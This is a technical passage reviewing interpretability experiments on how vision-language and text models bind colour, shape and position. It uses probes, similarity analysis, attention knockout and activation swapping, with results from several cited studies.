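Per-entry accuracy understates the gap between the summary token and the spatial tokens. The best probe on the summary token gets about 90% of the 64 entries in the object code right, and the probe on the spatial tokens gets about 99%. That is about six mistakes per image for the summary token and fewer than one for the spatial tokens.

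Nearly all of the linear probe's 5.7 bits from the summary token are information about which features are present, and only 0.3 bits go beyond that. A linear probe adds up evidence from separate dimensions of the vector, so it can detect "red square" only if the encoder has a direction for that combination. A quadratic probe can also multiply dimensions together, and it does far better. When Huang and colleagues made the quadratic probes for all red objects share their colour weights, and those for all squares share their shape weights, the loss rose by only 2.4 bits. Much of the binding information in the summary token therefore seems to consist of products between a colour part and a shape part.

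Huang and colleagues conclude that the summary token encodes less than half of the binding information. Their best probe recovered 48.5%, but this is a minimum, so the conclusion holds only if the probe extracted nearly all the binding information in the token. It may well have, since the four-layer network has about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic probe and recovered only 1.4 bits more.

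The stricter measure, which excludes information about features, gives 42.4% for the summary token and 94.1% for the spatial tokens. This measure is not a lower bound, because it subtracts one estimate from another and either could be wrong, but the gap between the two percentages is too large for such errors to matter much.

The 92% also needs careful interpretation, because the raw pixels already contain all 39.9 bits. Huang and colleagues prove that later layers can't add binding information, so an encoder can only lose or rearrange it. The result is interesting mainly because extracting the information from the spatial tokens takes only one weighted average and one quadratic formula.

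VLMs such as LLaVA pass the spatial tokens to their language models, which therefore probably receive most of what they need to keep features together. It is plausible, though not proven, that many binding errors arise later, when the language model has to find the right tokens. Huang and colleagues point out that their probes measure what is decodable, which a model's own readout may be unable to access. Each probe also has the advantage of a trained query for its object, while a VLM has to construct a query from the prompt. The probes are also given the correct answers for earlier objects, without which the quadratic probe's loss on the summary token rises from 22.0 to 27.3 bits.

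#### Crowded feature spaces and hidden objects

For their other comparisons, Huang and colleagues joined the summary token to the average of all the spatial tokens. Averaging mixes the objects together, so these shares, which all use the stricter measure, are lower than 92% and can be compared only with one another.

One comparison used CLIP ViT-L/14 with 224-pixel images and varied the number of colours and shapes from one to seven each, which raises the uncertainty about which features go together from zero to about 43 bits. The share of this uncertainty that CLIP captured fell as the scenes became more complex, but much more slowly than the number of possible scenes grew. With seven colours and seven shapes, CLIP still captured 47.7%, or roughly 20 bits. The 336-pixel version, which LLaVA-1.5 uses, captured 56.4%, so finer patches seem to help with binding as well as with small details.

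The occlusion test used 3D scenes rendered with the camera at five heights. From the highest position, where objects rarely hide one another, DINOv2-Large captured 58.7% of the binding information. The share fell with each lower camera position, to 45.0% at the lowest. Lowering the camera also changes how large the objects look and which sides are visible, so occlusion may not account for the whole drop.

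The 336-pixel CLIP captured 46.4% in photographs with colour labels. This figure is rougher because the calculation treats the objects in a photograph as independent, and nobody controls which ones appear together.

### Comparing tables of similarities

A probe needs training for every property it reads. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs none, and it tests a hypothesis about the whole arrangement of a model's vectors. It has four steps:

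1. Run the model on many trials and record one vector from each, always at the same layer and token.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of vectors, usually the cosine of the angle between them, and put the results in a table.
3. Make a second table with the similarities that a hypothesis predicts.
4. Correlate the two tables.

Suppose the target is a red square on the left in trial A, a red square on the right in B, a blue circle on the left in C and a blue circle on the right in D. The similarities in the second column are invented.

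| Pair of trials | Similarity of activations | Prediction if the vector encodes position | Prediction if it encodes features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| A and D | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B and D | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| C and D | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

The activations correlate at 0.99 with the position prediction and at −0.38 with the feature prediction, so these vectors mostly encode position. We can distinguish the two predictions because each object appears on both sides. If the red square were always on the left and the blue circle always on the right, the predictions would be identical, and so would their correlations with the activations.

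Assouel and colleagues used graded versions of both predictions. In their position table, the similarity between two trials is 1 − D/D_max, where D is the distance between the two objects' locations and D_max is the largest distance in the set. In their feature table, two trials score half a point for the same colour and half for the same shape.

A high correlation with the position table shows that the vectors differ by position, but it is weaker evidence that they encode position as a coordinate. If a model gave each grid cell an arbitrary label, with no similarity between neighbouring cells, its similarities would still correlate with the distance-based prediction at about 0.95 in a 2 × 2 grid, because the grid has so few distinct distances. In a 3 × 3 grid, the correlation would be about 0.69. This matters for position IDs, which could in principle be either coordinates or arbitrary labels.

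### Are the feature codes compositional?

In the RSA from *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B matched a compositional code at 0.93 and a conjunctive one at 0.63. This looks like moderately clear evidence for the compositional code, and working through the tables makes it clearer.

Haputhanthri and colleagues combined four colours with four letter shapes (L, T, H and E) to make 16 coloured letters. They showed each one alone at all 81 positions on a 9 × 9 grid and averaged the vectors of the patch that contained it across positions, which removes most of the information about location. They then compared the 16 averages at each layer.

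In the compositional table, each object has a similarity of 1 with itself, an intermediate value (say ½) with the six objects that share one of its features, and 0 with the nine that share neither. In the conjunctive table, each object has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with all others. With these values, the two tables correlate at 0.63, so a model with a perfectly compositional code would score 0.63 against the conjunctive prediction, the same score as Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

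No real model fits the compositional table perfectly, so a fairer baseline for a model's conjunctive score is 0.63 times its compositional score, which is what the overlap alone would produce.

| Model | Compositional score | Conjunctive score | Conjunctive score expected from overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

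The overlap explains most of the conjunctive score in all three models. The small excess might come from a conjunctive component, but noise could also produce it, because any quirk in one object's vector lowers its similarity to the other objects but not to itself. The conjunctive table predicts this same pattern.

In all three models, the compositional prediction fitted better than the conjunctive one at every layer. Gemma's compositional score is noticeably lower, and overlap with the conjunctive code can't explain this. Its vectors may have structure that neither table includes. For instance, some of the letters look more alike than others, but the compositional table treats all four as equally different.

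Each of these pictures contains only one object, so they show how a model represents an object's features when no other object is present. Two objects in the same picture might alter each other's vectors, which this test would not detect.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) applies RSA to text-only language models in a case where the hypotheses hardly overlap. Each problem lists two entities with their attributes and then repeats one of the entities as a query. Every problem appears in two versions that differ only in the order of the pairs, so the queried entity comes first in one and second in the other. If an attention head's output encodes the entity's place in the list (the binding ID), all the "first" prompts should resemble one another, as should all the "second" ones, which gives two solid blocks in the similarity table. If the output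 encodes the word, each prompt should resemble only the other version of the same problem, which gives a diagonal line. The heads identified as fetching binding IDs produced two clear blocks. The heads that retrieve the answer produced blocks and a diagonal, so their output seems to carry both kinds of information.

### Position first, then features

Assouel and colleagues applied RSA to the missing-object task in Qwen2-VL, layer by layer, using activations at the last token and at the commas in the prompt. In "This image contains a red square, a blue circle, a green triangle and a", the comma after "red square" follows the image and both words of the description, so its vector can draw on all of them. They found that this vector contains information about the object just named.

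| Token | Layers | What the activations encode most strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Comma after a named object | 14–17 | that object's position |
| Last token | 18–21 | the target's position |
| Last token | 23–26 | the target's colour and shape |

This order fits a process in which the model retrieves the locations of the named objects, identifies the remaining location, and only then retrieves the colour and shape found there.

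The vectors at the commas contain position codes even though the prompt doesn't give the red square's location. A comma's vector can contain that location only if attention heads have copied it from the image tokens.

Assouel and colleagues also plotted the last token's activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They used six objects, each with its own colour and shape, in six positions, with 200 trials for every pairing of object and position (7,200 in all). Each trial is a dot in a plot of the top two directions. At layer 19, the dots form separate clusters by position, while the six objects overlap completely. At layer 27, the dots cluster by object and the positions overlap.

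The layer-19 plot is good evidence that position codes are largely independent of content, since a red circle and a green triangle in the same place land in the same cluster. But the plots show only two directions out of thousands, so the overlap means only that features aren't among the largest sources of variation at layer 19. A probe might still find them in smaller ones. In the layer-27 plot, each colour always came with the same shape, so the clusters would look the same if the model had retrieved only the colour, which is the word it has to produce next.

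Assouel and colleagues found that position also comes before features at the last token in models other than Qwen2-VL: three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Idefics2-8B. They also used RSA to compare relative with absolute position, but their editing experiments test that distinction more directly.

#### An ambiguity at the last token

In these scenes every cell of the grid contains an object, and the prompt names all but one, so the named objects' cells determine the target's cell, and vice versa. The last token might therefore only accumulate the positions of the named objects, without the model identifying which object is left. In a 2 × 2 grid, two trials with the same target would then share all three named cells, and two trials with different targets would share two. The similarities would again be high for matching targets and lower for the rest. In RSA, this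 record of named positions could easily look like a code for the target's position, so the result at layers 18–21 doesn't establish that the model has selected an object by then.

A different task avoids this problem. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2-VL-7B three squares in a row or column and asked for the colour of the square on a given side of another. Copying the last token's activations from one run into another at layers 20–22 changed which square's colour the model reported. From layer 23 on, copying them transferred the colour itself. These layers are close to the RSA layers, and this method tests cause, as do the head-by-head patching experiments on the missing-object task.

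#### Where the position information comes from

Cui and colleagues also trained linear probes on the image tokens just after the projector, before the language model's first layer. The probes learned from 90 images to classify an object as first, second or third in its row or column, and they were almost perfect on 30 new images. The encoder thus supplies position information in the contents of the image tokens, so the language model doesn't have to compute it from scratch.

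When Cui and colleagues ran the same probes on background tokens, the predictions formed strips across the image, each in line with one of the objects. They take this to mean that background tokens encode the order of nearby objects. A simpler explanation may be that each token encodes only its own coordinates. The probes can output only three answers, so every background token gets assigned to one of the objects. Tokens in the left third of the image would be labeled "first", and the strips would look much the same. Order and location are hard to tell apart in a fixed layout with three evenly spaced objects. Cui and colleagues attribute the strips to the encoder's position encoding. They then swapped the strips between images to test whether the information affects the answer.

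### When the question comes before the image

In most of these experiments, the image comes before the question. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) reversed the order in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, so that the language model's layers could alter the image tokens based on the question.

Each of their pictures contained three objects with no colour or shape in common. For each layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they trained a probe to tell from an object's image tokens whether the question was about that object. For "What shapes are above the green square?", the object above the square counts as relevant and the third object as irrelevant. Probe accuracy was near chance (50%) in the early layers and highest in the middle to late ones. It stayed at chance in every layer when the text before the image was empty, described every object in the picture, or described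 objects that weren't there. The probes therefore seem to detect a marker that the question is about an object, since mentioning the object isn't enough to produce the effect.

Song and colleagues then measured how strongly an object's tokens encode its own colour and shape. To get a direction for "red", they took images with no text before them and subtracted the average vector of all objects from the average vector of red objects. The further a token's vector extends along that direction, the more strongly it encodes red. A prompt to focus on shape or colour mainly strengthened the encoding of that attribute in each object's tokens. A spatial question strengthened the encoding of both the colour and the shape of the relevant object in the late layers, while the encoding of colours and shapes that weren't in the picture changed little.

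This increase came several layers after the mark for relevance first became readable. Selection similarly comes before features at the last token in the missing-object task, although here the sequence occurs in the image tokens. The increase could also reduce binding errors when an attention head splits its weight between two objects, because the one with the stronger colour code contributes more to the result. A prompt that follows the image can't have this effect on the image tokens, which might make the usual version of the missing-object task harder.

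To test whether the model uses the mark, Song and colleagues added the mark's direction to irrelevant objects and subtracted it from relevant ones. This changed the answer as intended in about 60% of trials on counting questions and in nearly all trials on yes/no and spatial questions.

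## Blocking and swapping token activations

A probe can detect information that the model's answer doesn't depend on. To test for dependence, researchers block later tokens from attending to a token or replace its activations with those from another run. For example, when a model is given the picture of a red square and a blue circle with the prompt "This image contains a red square and a", the circle's color can reach the last token by two routes. An attention head at the last token may copy the color directly from the circle's image tokens, or the color may first be copied to earlier words in the prompt and from there to the last token. Blocking one route shows whether the answer depends on it.

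### Attention knockout

Attention knockout blocks chosen connections between tokens and leaves the rest of the network alone. The researcher adds a second mask to the attention scores before the softmax:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M + M_ko)

M is the usual causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones. M_ko[p, q] is −∞ if p is a receiving token and q is a blocked source token, and 0 otherwise. A score of −∞ becomes an attention weight of zero, so p gets nothing directly from q in that layer, though p may still get the same information through a third token.

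Blocking attention to one object's tokens increases the weights on the remaining tokens, because the weights must still add up to one. Suppose a head at the last token gives 50% of its weight to the circle, 20% to the square and 30% to the text. Blocking the circle raises the square's share to 40% and the text's to 60%. If the model now answers "red", the square's color, one reason may be that blocking the circle doubled the square's contribution. A drop in accuracy after blocking is therefore easier to interpret than the particular wrong answers.

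Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, applied the method to InternVL2-76B, an open VLM with 80 layers. They used 80 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, with the prompt "describe the image". In the unmodified model, after the first few layers, most of the attention from the generated words went to the prompt, although it made up less than 5% of the sequence and was the same for every image.

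To score the effect of a knockout, a language model listed the objects in the original and altered descriptions and matched the two lists. The F1 score is high if the altered description keeps the original's objects and adds few new ones. Ambiguous matches limited the score to about 0.8 even when a knockout had almost no effect, so about 0.8 is the practical maximum.

| Blocked connections | F1 |
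|---|---|
| From image to generated tokens, all layers | 0.4 |
| From image to prompt tokens, all layers | 0 |
| Either or both of these, except in layers 20–40 | 0.75–0.81 |

When the generated tokens can't attend to the image, the model's descriptions keep some details but lose or change others. For one photograph, the model still described a black cat in a white sink but no longer mentioned the tap or the toothpaste. For another, it still mentioned a uniformed man's cap but called it black instead of white.

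The score of zero is harder to interpret, because the model's responses under this knockout were mostly apologies that it couldn't describe images. Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the prompt tokens hold a compressed representation of the whole image, which the model needs. But the tokens might supply something simpler, such as a signal that an image is present, and the model might refuse without it. The score of 0.4 is better evidence that the prompt tokens carry image content, because in that condition everything the model got right about the image had to pass through them.

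The last row of the table shows that a quarter of the layers are enough for nearly all of the transfer. Blocking the image from layer 40 onwards also did little harm.

#### Colour comes from the image tokens

Kaduri and colleagues also tested what kind of content the prompt tokens carry. They processed each image once with the prompt "describe the image", kept only some of the resulting activations, and then asked yes/no questions, on which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

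| What the model could still use | Colour questions | Scene questions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86.7% | 83.5% |
| Prompt tokens and the most attended 5% of image tokens | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| Prompt tokens and the most attended 2% | 70.0% | 80.3% |
| Prompt tokens only | 46.7% | 73.5% |

The prompt tokens were fairly useful for recognising the type of scene but useless for colour. The model computed them before it received any question, so they might have contained more colour information if the prompt had asked for it. For a generic description, though, colours seem to depend on direct access to the image tokens.

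Kaduri and colleagues also checked where in the image the model gets such details. They took 231 objects that dropped out of the descriptions when generated tokens couldn't attend to the image. For each object, they found the image token that received the most attention from the words describing it in the original run. In layers 30–40, this token was on the object or within one token of it 72.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% in the first ten layers. Attention weights alone are correlational evidence, but the model loses these details without direct access to the image, and its attention usually peaks on or near the object in the layers that carry the transfer. The model therefore probably retrieves the details from that part of the image.

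### Mirror swapping

Knockout removes information. Swapping replaces it with information that should lead to a different answer, which makes the result easier to interpret. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, used mirrored photographs for this:

1. Run the model on a photograph with a question such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?"
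2. Run it on the mirror image with the same question, so that the correct answer is reversed.
3. At a chosen layer, copy activations from the mirrored run into the original run for one group of tokens: all image tokens, all text tokens, or only the words that name the objects.
4. Let the original run continue from that layer, and measure the probability of its original correct answer.

They express the effect as a fraction of the change that mirroring the whole image produces:

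belief shift = (P_original − P_swapped) / (P_original − P_mirrored)

Suppose the probability of "left" is 0.9 for the original photograph and 0.1 for its mirror image. If a swap lowers it to 0.3, the belief shift is (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means the model answers as it would for the mirror image.

Image tokens had a strong effect in early layers, but the effect faded with depth. Text tokens had an increasing effect in later layers. Object words had an effect only in a narrow band of middle layers.

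Part of this pattern would appear in any model of this design. Before the first layer, the text tokens are identical in both runs, so only swapping image tokens can change the answer. After the last layer, swapping image tokens has no effect because the model computes its answer from the final text token alone. The informative parts are the depth at which the two curves cross and the result for the object words. The words "dog" and "cat" are the same in both runs, but in the middle layers their activations contain enough information about the layout to change the answer. Kang and colleagues call this information a spatial ID, and they then extracted these IDs and used them to steer answers.

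The result fits the decoding evidence from the missing-object task, where, in the middle layers, the comma after a named object encodes that object's position. But the missing-object prompt never names the target, so no word in it can hold the target's location as "dog" does here. The model therefore has to work out the location at the end of the prompt, and Assouel and colleagues trace this step to particular attention heads.

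#### The colour control

As a control, Kang and colleagues changed the colours of the second image instead of mirroring it, and kept the left/right question. They expected little effect because the correct answer stays the same. The belief shifts were mostly noise and ranged from about −20 to 20.

These extreme values come from the formula. If recolouring moves the probability of "left" only from 0.90 to 0.89, the denominator is 0.01, and a swap that happens to move the probability by 0.1 gets a score of 10 or −10. Kang and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that mirror swapping isolates spatial information. The contrast does suggest that the clean mirror curves aren't just a side effect of swapping activations between any two images, but a ratio with a denominator near zero can't establish much more than that. The raw changes in probability would have been a better control.

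The control also doesn't show how colour information moves through the model, because the prompt didn't ask for a colour and answering it didn't require moving one into the text. A proper test would keep the objects in place, change one object's colour, and ask for that colour. The denominator would then be large, and the same three swaps would show whether an object's colour passes through the word that names it or goes directly from the image to the last token.

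### Moving a position code without moving the colour

The experiments of Cui and colleagues come closer, because they did ask for colours. Suppose a picture has a red square on the left, a green one in the middle and a blue one on the right, and the model must name the colour of the square to the left of the green one. A second picture has the red and blue squares swapped. Cui and colleagues replaced the vectors of the red square in the first picture with those of the red square in the second, and did the same for the blue square. Each position in the first picture still has a square of its original colour, but the outer squares' vectors now come from the opposite side. If the model relies on position information inside the vectors, it should answer "blue" instead of "red".

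In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping only the squares' own tokens did not reliably change the answer at any layer, but swapping each square together with the vertical strip of background around it did. The strip swap worked on the image tokens entering the language model and at layers up to about 24 of 28. The background strips that probes had labelled "first" or "third" therefore influence the answer.

The two swaps differ greatly in size. The image has 12 × 12 tokens. Each square covers 4 of them, while each strip is 4 columns wide and covers 48, so the two strips together make up two thirds of the image. The experiment shows that position information outside the object matters, but not that the entire strip is needed. A narrow margin around each square might have been enough.

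Cui and colleagues then removed the encoder's position information. They replaced each square's vectors with those of a same-coloured square alone in the centre of another image, and all background vectors with those of an empty image. Accuracy dropped substantially but stayed above the 33% expected from guessing. After this change, swapping just the squares' tokens did change the answer, but only in layers 11–20. The language model can apparently compute its own position code and attach it to the objects. Because the experiment used only cases that the model still got right without the encoder's position information, it shows what the model can do as a backup. It is weaker evidence of how much this code contributes when the encoder's information is intact.

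Image tokens also stay important for longer here than in the mirror experiment, plausibly because the questions differ. The model can answer "left or right?" without further use of the image once the object words contain their locations, but it still has to retrieve the colour from the image to answer a colour question. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the two experiments used different models and swapped different sets of tokens.

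### Which image tokens matter for locating an object

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, tested models on two tasks using COCO photographs. For localisation, the model had to give the coordinates of a box around a named object. For classification, it had to list the objects in the picture. They kept only photographs with a single object of the category in question, and only cases where the models stopped reporting the object after an editing program painted it out. This excludes objects that a model can infer from the background, such as a keyboard in front of a monitor.

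Removing a token meant replacing it with an average vector from a large set of other images, and shuffling tokens meant moving their contents to different places in the sequence. The localisation score is the success rate averaged over three thresholds for how well the box must fit.

| Change to the image tokens | LLaVA-1.5-7B, localisation | LLaVA-1.5-7B, classification | InternVL3.5-8B, localisation | InternVL3.5-8B, classification |
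|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 58.1% | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| Object's tokens removed | 5.9% | 19.4% | 11.3% | 33.2% |
| Similar number of random tokens removed | 35.1% | 56.6% | 70.5% | 83.0% |
| Tokens shuffled within the object | 35.3% | 58.4% | 37.7% | 83.2% |
| All image tokens shuffled | 1.9% | 62.4% | 4.7% | 81.2% |

Both tasks depend heavily on the object's tokens, which make up only about 8% of the image in LLaVA. When these tokens were removed, the models still listed the object in 19–33% of cases, perhaps because the encoder had already mixed some information about the object into the surrounding tokens. Also removing one ring of tokens around the object reduced LLaVA's classification score further, to 11%.

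In another test, Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied randomly chosen tokens from the object into the ring just outside it. The predicted box grew by about the same amount, even though the added tokens were jumbled and might, for example, put an eye below a mouth. The researchers call this "containerization", meaning that the object's tokens jointly mark out its extent and their arrangement inside that area largely doesn't matter.

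The shuffling results support this claim for LLaVA but much less well for InternVL3.5, which lost almost half its localisation score when the tokens moved only within the object. Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the drop as slight across the models, but it was large for InternVL3.5. That model's score may have fallen further because it more often meets the strictest standard for a box, where small displacements of the edges matter most. It also receives each object twice, once in a view of the whole image and once in enlarged tiles, and shuffling may disturb the correspondence between the two.

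The model could still classify objects after all the tokens were shuffled, so each token evidently contains enough information about its object for the model to name it regardless of the token's position. This is encouraging for binding, because a colour and a shape encoded in the same token move together. However, the task only involved naming categories, so it doesn't show that the model would still match each shape with the right colour after a shuffle.

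Schaumlöffel and colleagues also used attention knockout, blocking all later tokens from attending to the object's tokens in four layers at a time. Blocking did the most damage in the early to middle layers of LLaVA and in the middle to late layers of InternVL3.5. The depth at which a model reads the image therefore varies, and the range that Kaduri and colleagues found for InternVL2 doesn't directly apply to other models. Blocking a single layer had less effect than blocking a group, which suggests the model collects information about an object over several layers.

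They trained classifiers to predict the row and column of each image token. Accuracy was low just after the projector, except at the image's corners, then rose inside the language model, peaking around layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 7 in InternVL3.5. They infer that the language model reconstructs the layout, which seems to conflict with Cui and colleagues' view that the encoder is the main source of position information. Both may be right about the models they tested, since Cui and colleagues studied Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral models, whose encoders may preserve more about position. Cui and colleagues' probes also had to distinguish only three places in a row or column, which is far easier than picking one of 24 rows in LLaVA.

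### Binding IDs in text

In an image, the circle's colour and shape start out in the same tokens, but text usually puts an entity and its attribute in different tokens. If a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, a language model must connect "Bob" with "Thailand" to answer that Bob lives in Bangkok. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that the model does this by adding matching markers, called binding IDs, to both words.

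In their account, the activations of entity e and attribute a in pair number k are

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f vectors encode the content, such as "Bob" or "Thailand". The b vectors are the binding ID and depend only on the pair's number. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the attribute whose ID matches Bob's. The entity and the attribute don't need identical b vectors, as long as the model can match them.

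Feng and Steinhardt tested this with three kinds of swap, mainly in LLaMA-30B, a text-only model. In each, they changed some of the stored activations for the context, kept the rest fixed, and then asked the question.

The researchers replaced the activations of the first country with those of the first country in another text. If that text began with someone who lives in the capital of Italy, the model should place Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok, because the new activations also carry the ID for the first pair. The results matched this prediction for both entities and attributes.

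*Changing apparent positions.* Rotary position embeddings affect only the attention scores, so an experimenter can make a token appear to be elsewhere in the text without changing its vector. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names, or of the two countries, hardly affected which country the model assigned to each name, though the model had a slight general preference for attributes that appeared later. The link between a name and its country must therefore be in the vectors.

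ID vectors can't be read directly, but the difference between two of them is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the first attribute's activations from the second's and averaged the result over 500 samples, which cancelled out the content and left Δ_A = b_A(1) − b_A(0). They then swapped the two IDs by adding Δ_A to "France" and subtracting it from "Thailand". Accuracy on the question about the first person fell from 99% to 0%.

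A score of 0% is more informative than one of about 50%, which a model with damaged activations would get by guessing. This model consistently gave the other person's city, a binding error that the experimenters produced deliberately. Exchanging the IDs of the names had the same effect. When they exchanged both, the two changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to 97%. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing. The scoring considers only the two attributes in the text, so it would miss any other answer, but this hardly affects the contrast between 0% and 97%.

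The distance between IDs also affects accuracy. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs artificial IDs that were close together, accuracy fell to around 50%. IDs further apart worked well, including combinations that the model had not produced itself. Binding errors could therefore arise from markers that are too similar. If a VLM uses location codes as markers, it might confuse neighbouring objects more often than distant ones, but this is a guess, since these experiments involved only text.

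The IDs are partly interchangeable between tasks. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the IDs with ones from a different task. Accuracy on the capitals task was 71% with IDs from texts about coloured shapes, compared with 88% with the task's own IDs and 31% with random vectors.

In a multiple-choice task, however, the instruction-tuned model Tulu-13B seemed to store each option's letter directly in the activations of the option's text, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. Copying the activations for the word piece "ative" and the space after it from one prompt to the other was enough to change which letter the model gave, although both prompts had the same characters there. A binding ID could not have had this effect, because it would have been identical in the two prompts. The image tokens of a blue circle are more like direct binding than like the separate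 tokens "Bob" and "Thailand", because they hold both its color and its shape. A VLM needs a separate marker mainly when it has to connect an object to something outside the object's own tokens.

### An object in the image and an item in the text

Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi tested a case of this kind with the Shapes Task in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding* (2025). The image shows two 3D objects, such as a green sphere and a red cube. The text says that the green object contains item P and the red object contains item I, then asks which item the sphere contains. The word "sphere" appears only in the question, so the model has to connect the sphere in the image with "green object" in the text and then with P.

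When the swaps were repeated in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, replacing the sphere's image tokens with those of a cone from another image made the model assign P to the cone. The cone's colour didn't match the text, but this made no difference. Before the swap, when asked about the cone, which wasn't in the picture, the model gave P and I similar probabilities. Afterwards, it gave P about 45 times the probability of I.

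They then exchanged the estimated IDs of the two objects, items or colour words:

| Exchanged IDs | Accuracy for first object | Accuracy for second object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Objects in the image | 0% | 5% |
| Items in the text | 5% | 0% |
| Colour words in the text | 100% | 100% |
| Objects and items | 100% | 95% |

The pattern is the same as in text. Exchanging one side makes the model give the wrong object's item, and exchanging both restores the answer. Exchanging the colour words' activations had no effect, even though these words are the only link between image and text. The swaps took place after the model had processed the whole context. By then, it could already have used "green" to give P the same marker as the sphere, and would no longer need the colour word. The experiment shows how the model uses the markers once they are in place, but provides little evidence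 about how it assigns them.

The objects always occupied the same two places in the image. To estimate the difference between the two object IDs, Saravanan and colleagues compared an image in which an object came first with one in which the same object came second, so its location changed along with its order. The vector they call a binding ID may therefore largely encode location. This wouldn't undermine the finding that a content-free marker links the object to its item, but the experiment can't distinguish an arbitrary label from a position ID. Placing the objects at random would help distinguish them.

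The swaps also worked best when they included a three-token margin around the object, which enlarged the region from 5 × 5 to 11 × 11 tokens in each of the two crops containing the object. As with the strips in Qwen2-VL, some of the relevant information lies in the background. Results from one model and one layout are limited evidence about VLMs in general, but the near-total reversals are hard to explain without some shared marker.

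### Positional and symbolic binding

A model can also connect two things by matching their content. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) compared the two strategies with a text task similar to the Shapes Task. A prompt might list a red circle and a green triangle, state that the circle is item A and the triangle is item B, and then ask which item goes with "red".

With positional binding, the model encodes that "red" and the circle are both in the first pair, then selects the item with the matching number, without copying the colour to the circle. With symbolic binding, it copies "red" into the activations of "circle", and from there into the circle's entry in the list of items, then picks the entry that now contains "red". Some of the trained models used the shape as the key instead of the colour.

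Assouel and colleagues call their position IDs "symbolic" because the IDs stand for an object independently of its features. In Buzeta and colleagues' terms, however, a code for an object's place is closer to positional binding, and so is a binding ID that numbers the pairs in a text.

Buzeta and colleagues trained a small 12-layer transformer from scratch on texts listing up to eight coloured shapes. It solved these perfectly but averaged only 37.2% accuracy on longer texts. They then trained it on images of the shapes instead of written lists, and afterwards on text again, still with at most eight shapes. Its accuracy on longer texts rose to 69.5%.

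The cause could be sequence length rather than vision, because an image takes up many more tokens than a short list. As a control, the text model was trained with filler tokens between the pairs.

| Training | Accuracy on texts with more than eight objects |
|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% |
| Text with filler tokens | 57.5% |
| Text and images | 69.5% |
| Text and images, with filler tokens at the end | 83.6% |

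According to the detailed training procedure, the model later trained on images had already been trained once with filler tokens. Its 69.5% should therefore be compared with 57.5%, which means that training on images and then on text added 12 points, not the 32 implied by the table. The two percentages have standard errors of 3.3 and 6.8 points, so even the 12-point gain is uncertain.

Swapping activations gives better evidence of a change in strategy. Buzeta and colleagues built pairs of prompts for which positional and symbolic binding predict different answers, then copied activations from one prompt's run into the other's. In the last layer, the text-only model relied almost entirely on positional binding, and the filler tokens made only a modest difference. The models trained on images relied mainly on symbolic binding, and continued to do so when they returned to text.

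The proposed explanation is that objects can be anywhere in an image, so counting pairs in a list stops working. This explains the loss of the counting strategy but doesn't rule out location as a link between attributes. A model can still use the location of red to find the circle, as the position IDs in larger VLMs suggest. Content matching may also be easier to learn from images because the same tokens carry both colour and shape.

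Pretrained models show a smaller shift in the same direction. The ratio of symbolic to positional effects rose from 1.38 in Qwen2 to 1.50 in Qwen2-VL, from 1.22 in Qwen2.5 to 1.28 in Qwen2.5-VL, and from 1.82 in Qwen3 to 2.46 in Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL-8B was also better than Qwen3-8B at retrieving facts from long texts (76.0% versus 62.6%). The text and vision versions differ in more than their exposure to images, so other parts of their training may have contributed.

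Matching by content would not be enough to single out an object in the grid of red and blue squares and circles, because each colour and each shape fits two objects, while each location fits only one.

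## Patching attention heads in the missing-object task

Suppose an image has an orange triangle on the left and a purple triangle on the right, and the prompt is "There is an orange triangle and a". Both objects are triangles, so the shape can't identify the target, and the model has yet to retrieve the colour. Assouel and colleagues propose that the model uses location instead, in three stages, each with its own set of attention heads:

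1. **ID retrieval.** At the words "orange triangle", heads match the description to the image and copy that object's position ID, here "left", into the prompt tokens.
2. **ID selection.** At the last token, "a", heads read the IDs of the objects that the prompt has named and output the target's ID, "right".
3. **Feature retrieval.** Later heads at the last token use "right" as a query, attend to the image tokens there and copy "purple".

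"Left" and "right" here stand for vectors that the model computes. The layer-by-layer similarity results fit this order. To find out what each attention head causes, Assouel and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, a procedure they call causal mediation analysis.

### Scoring a single head

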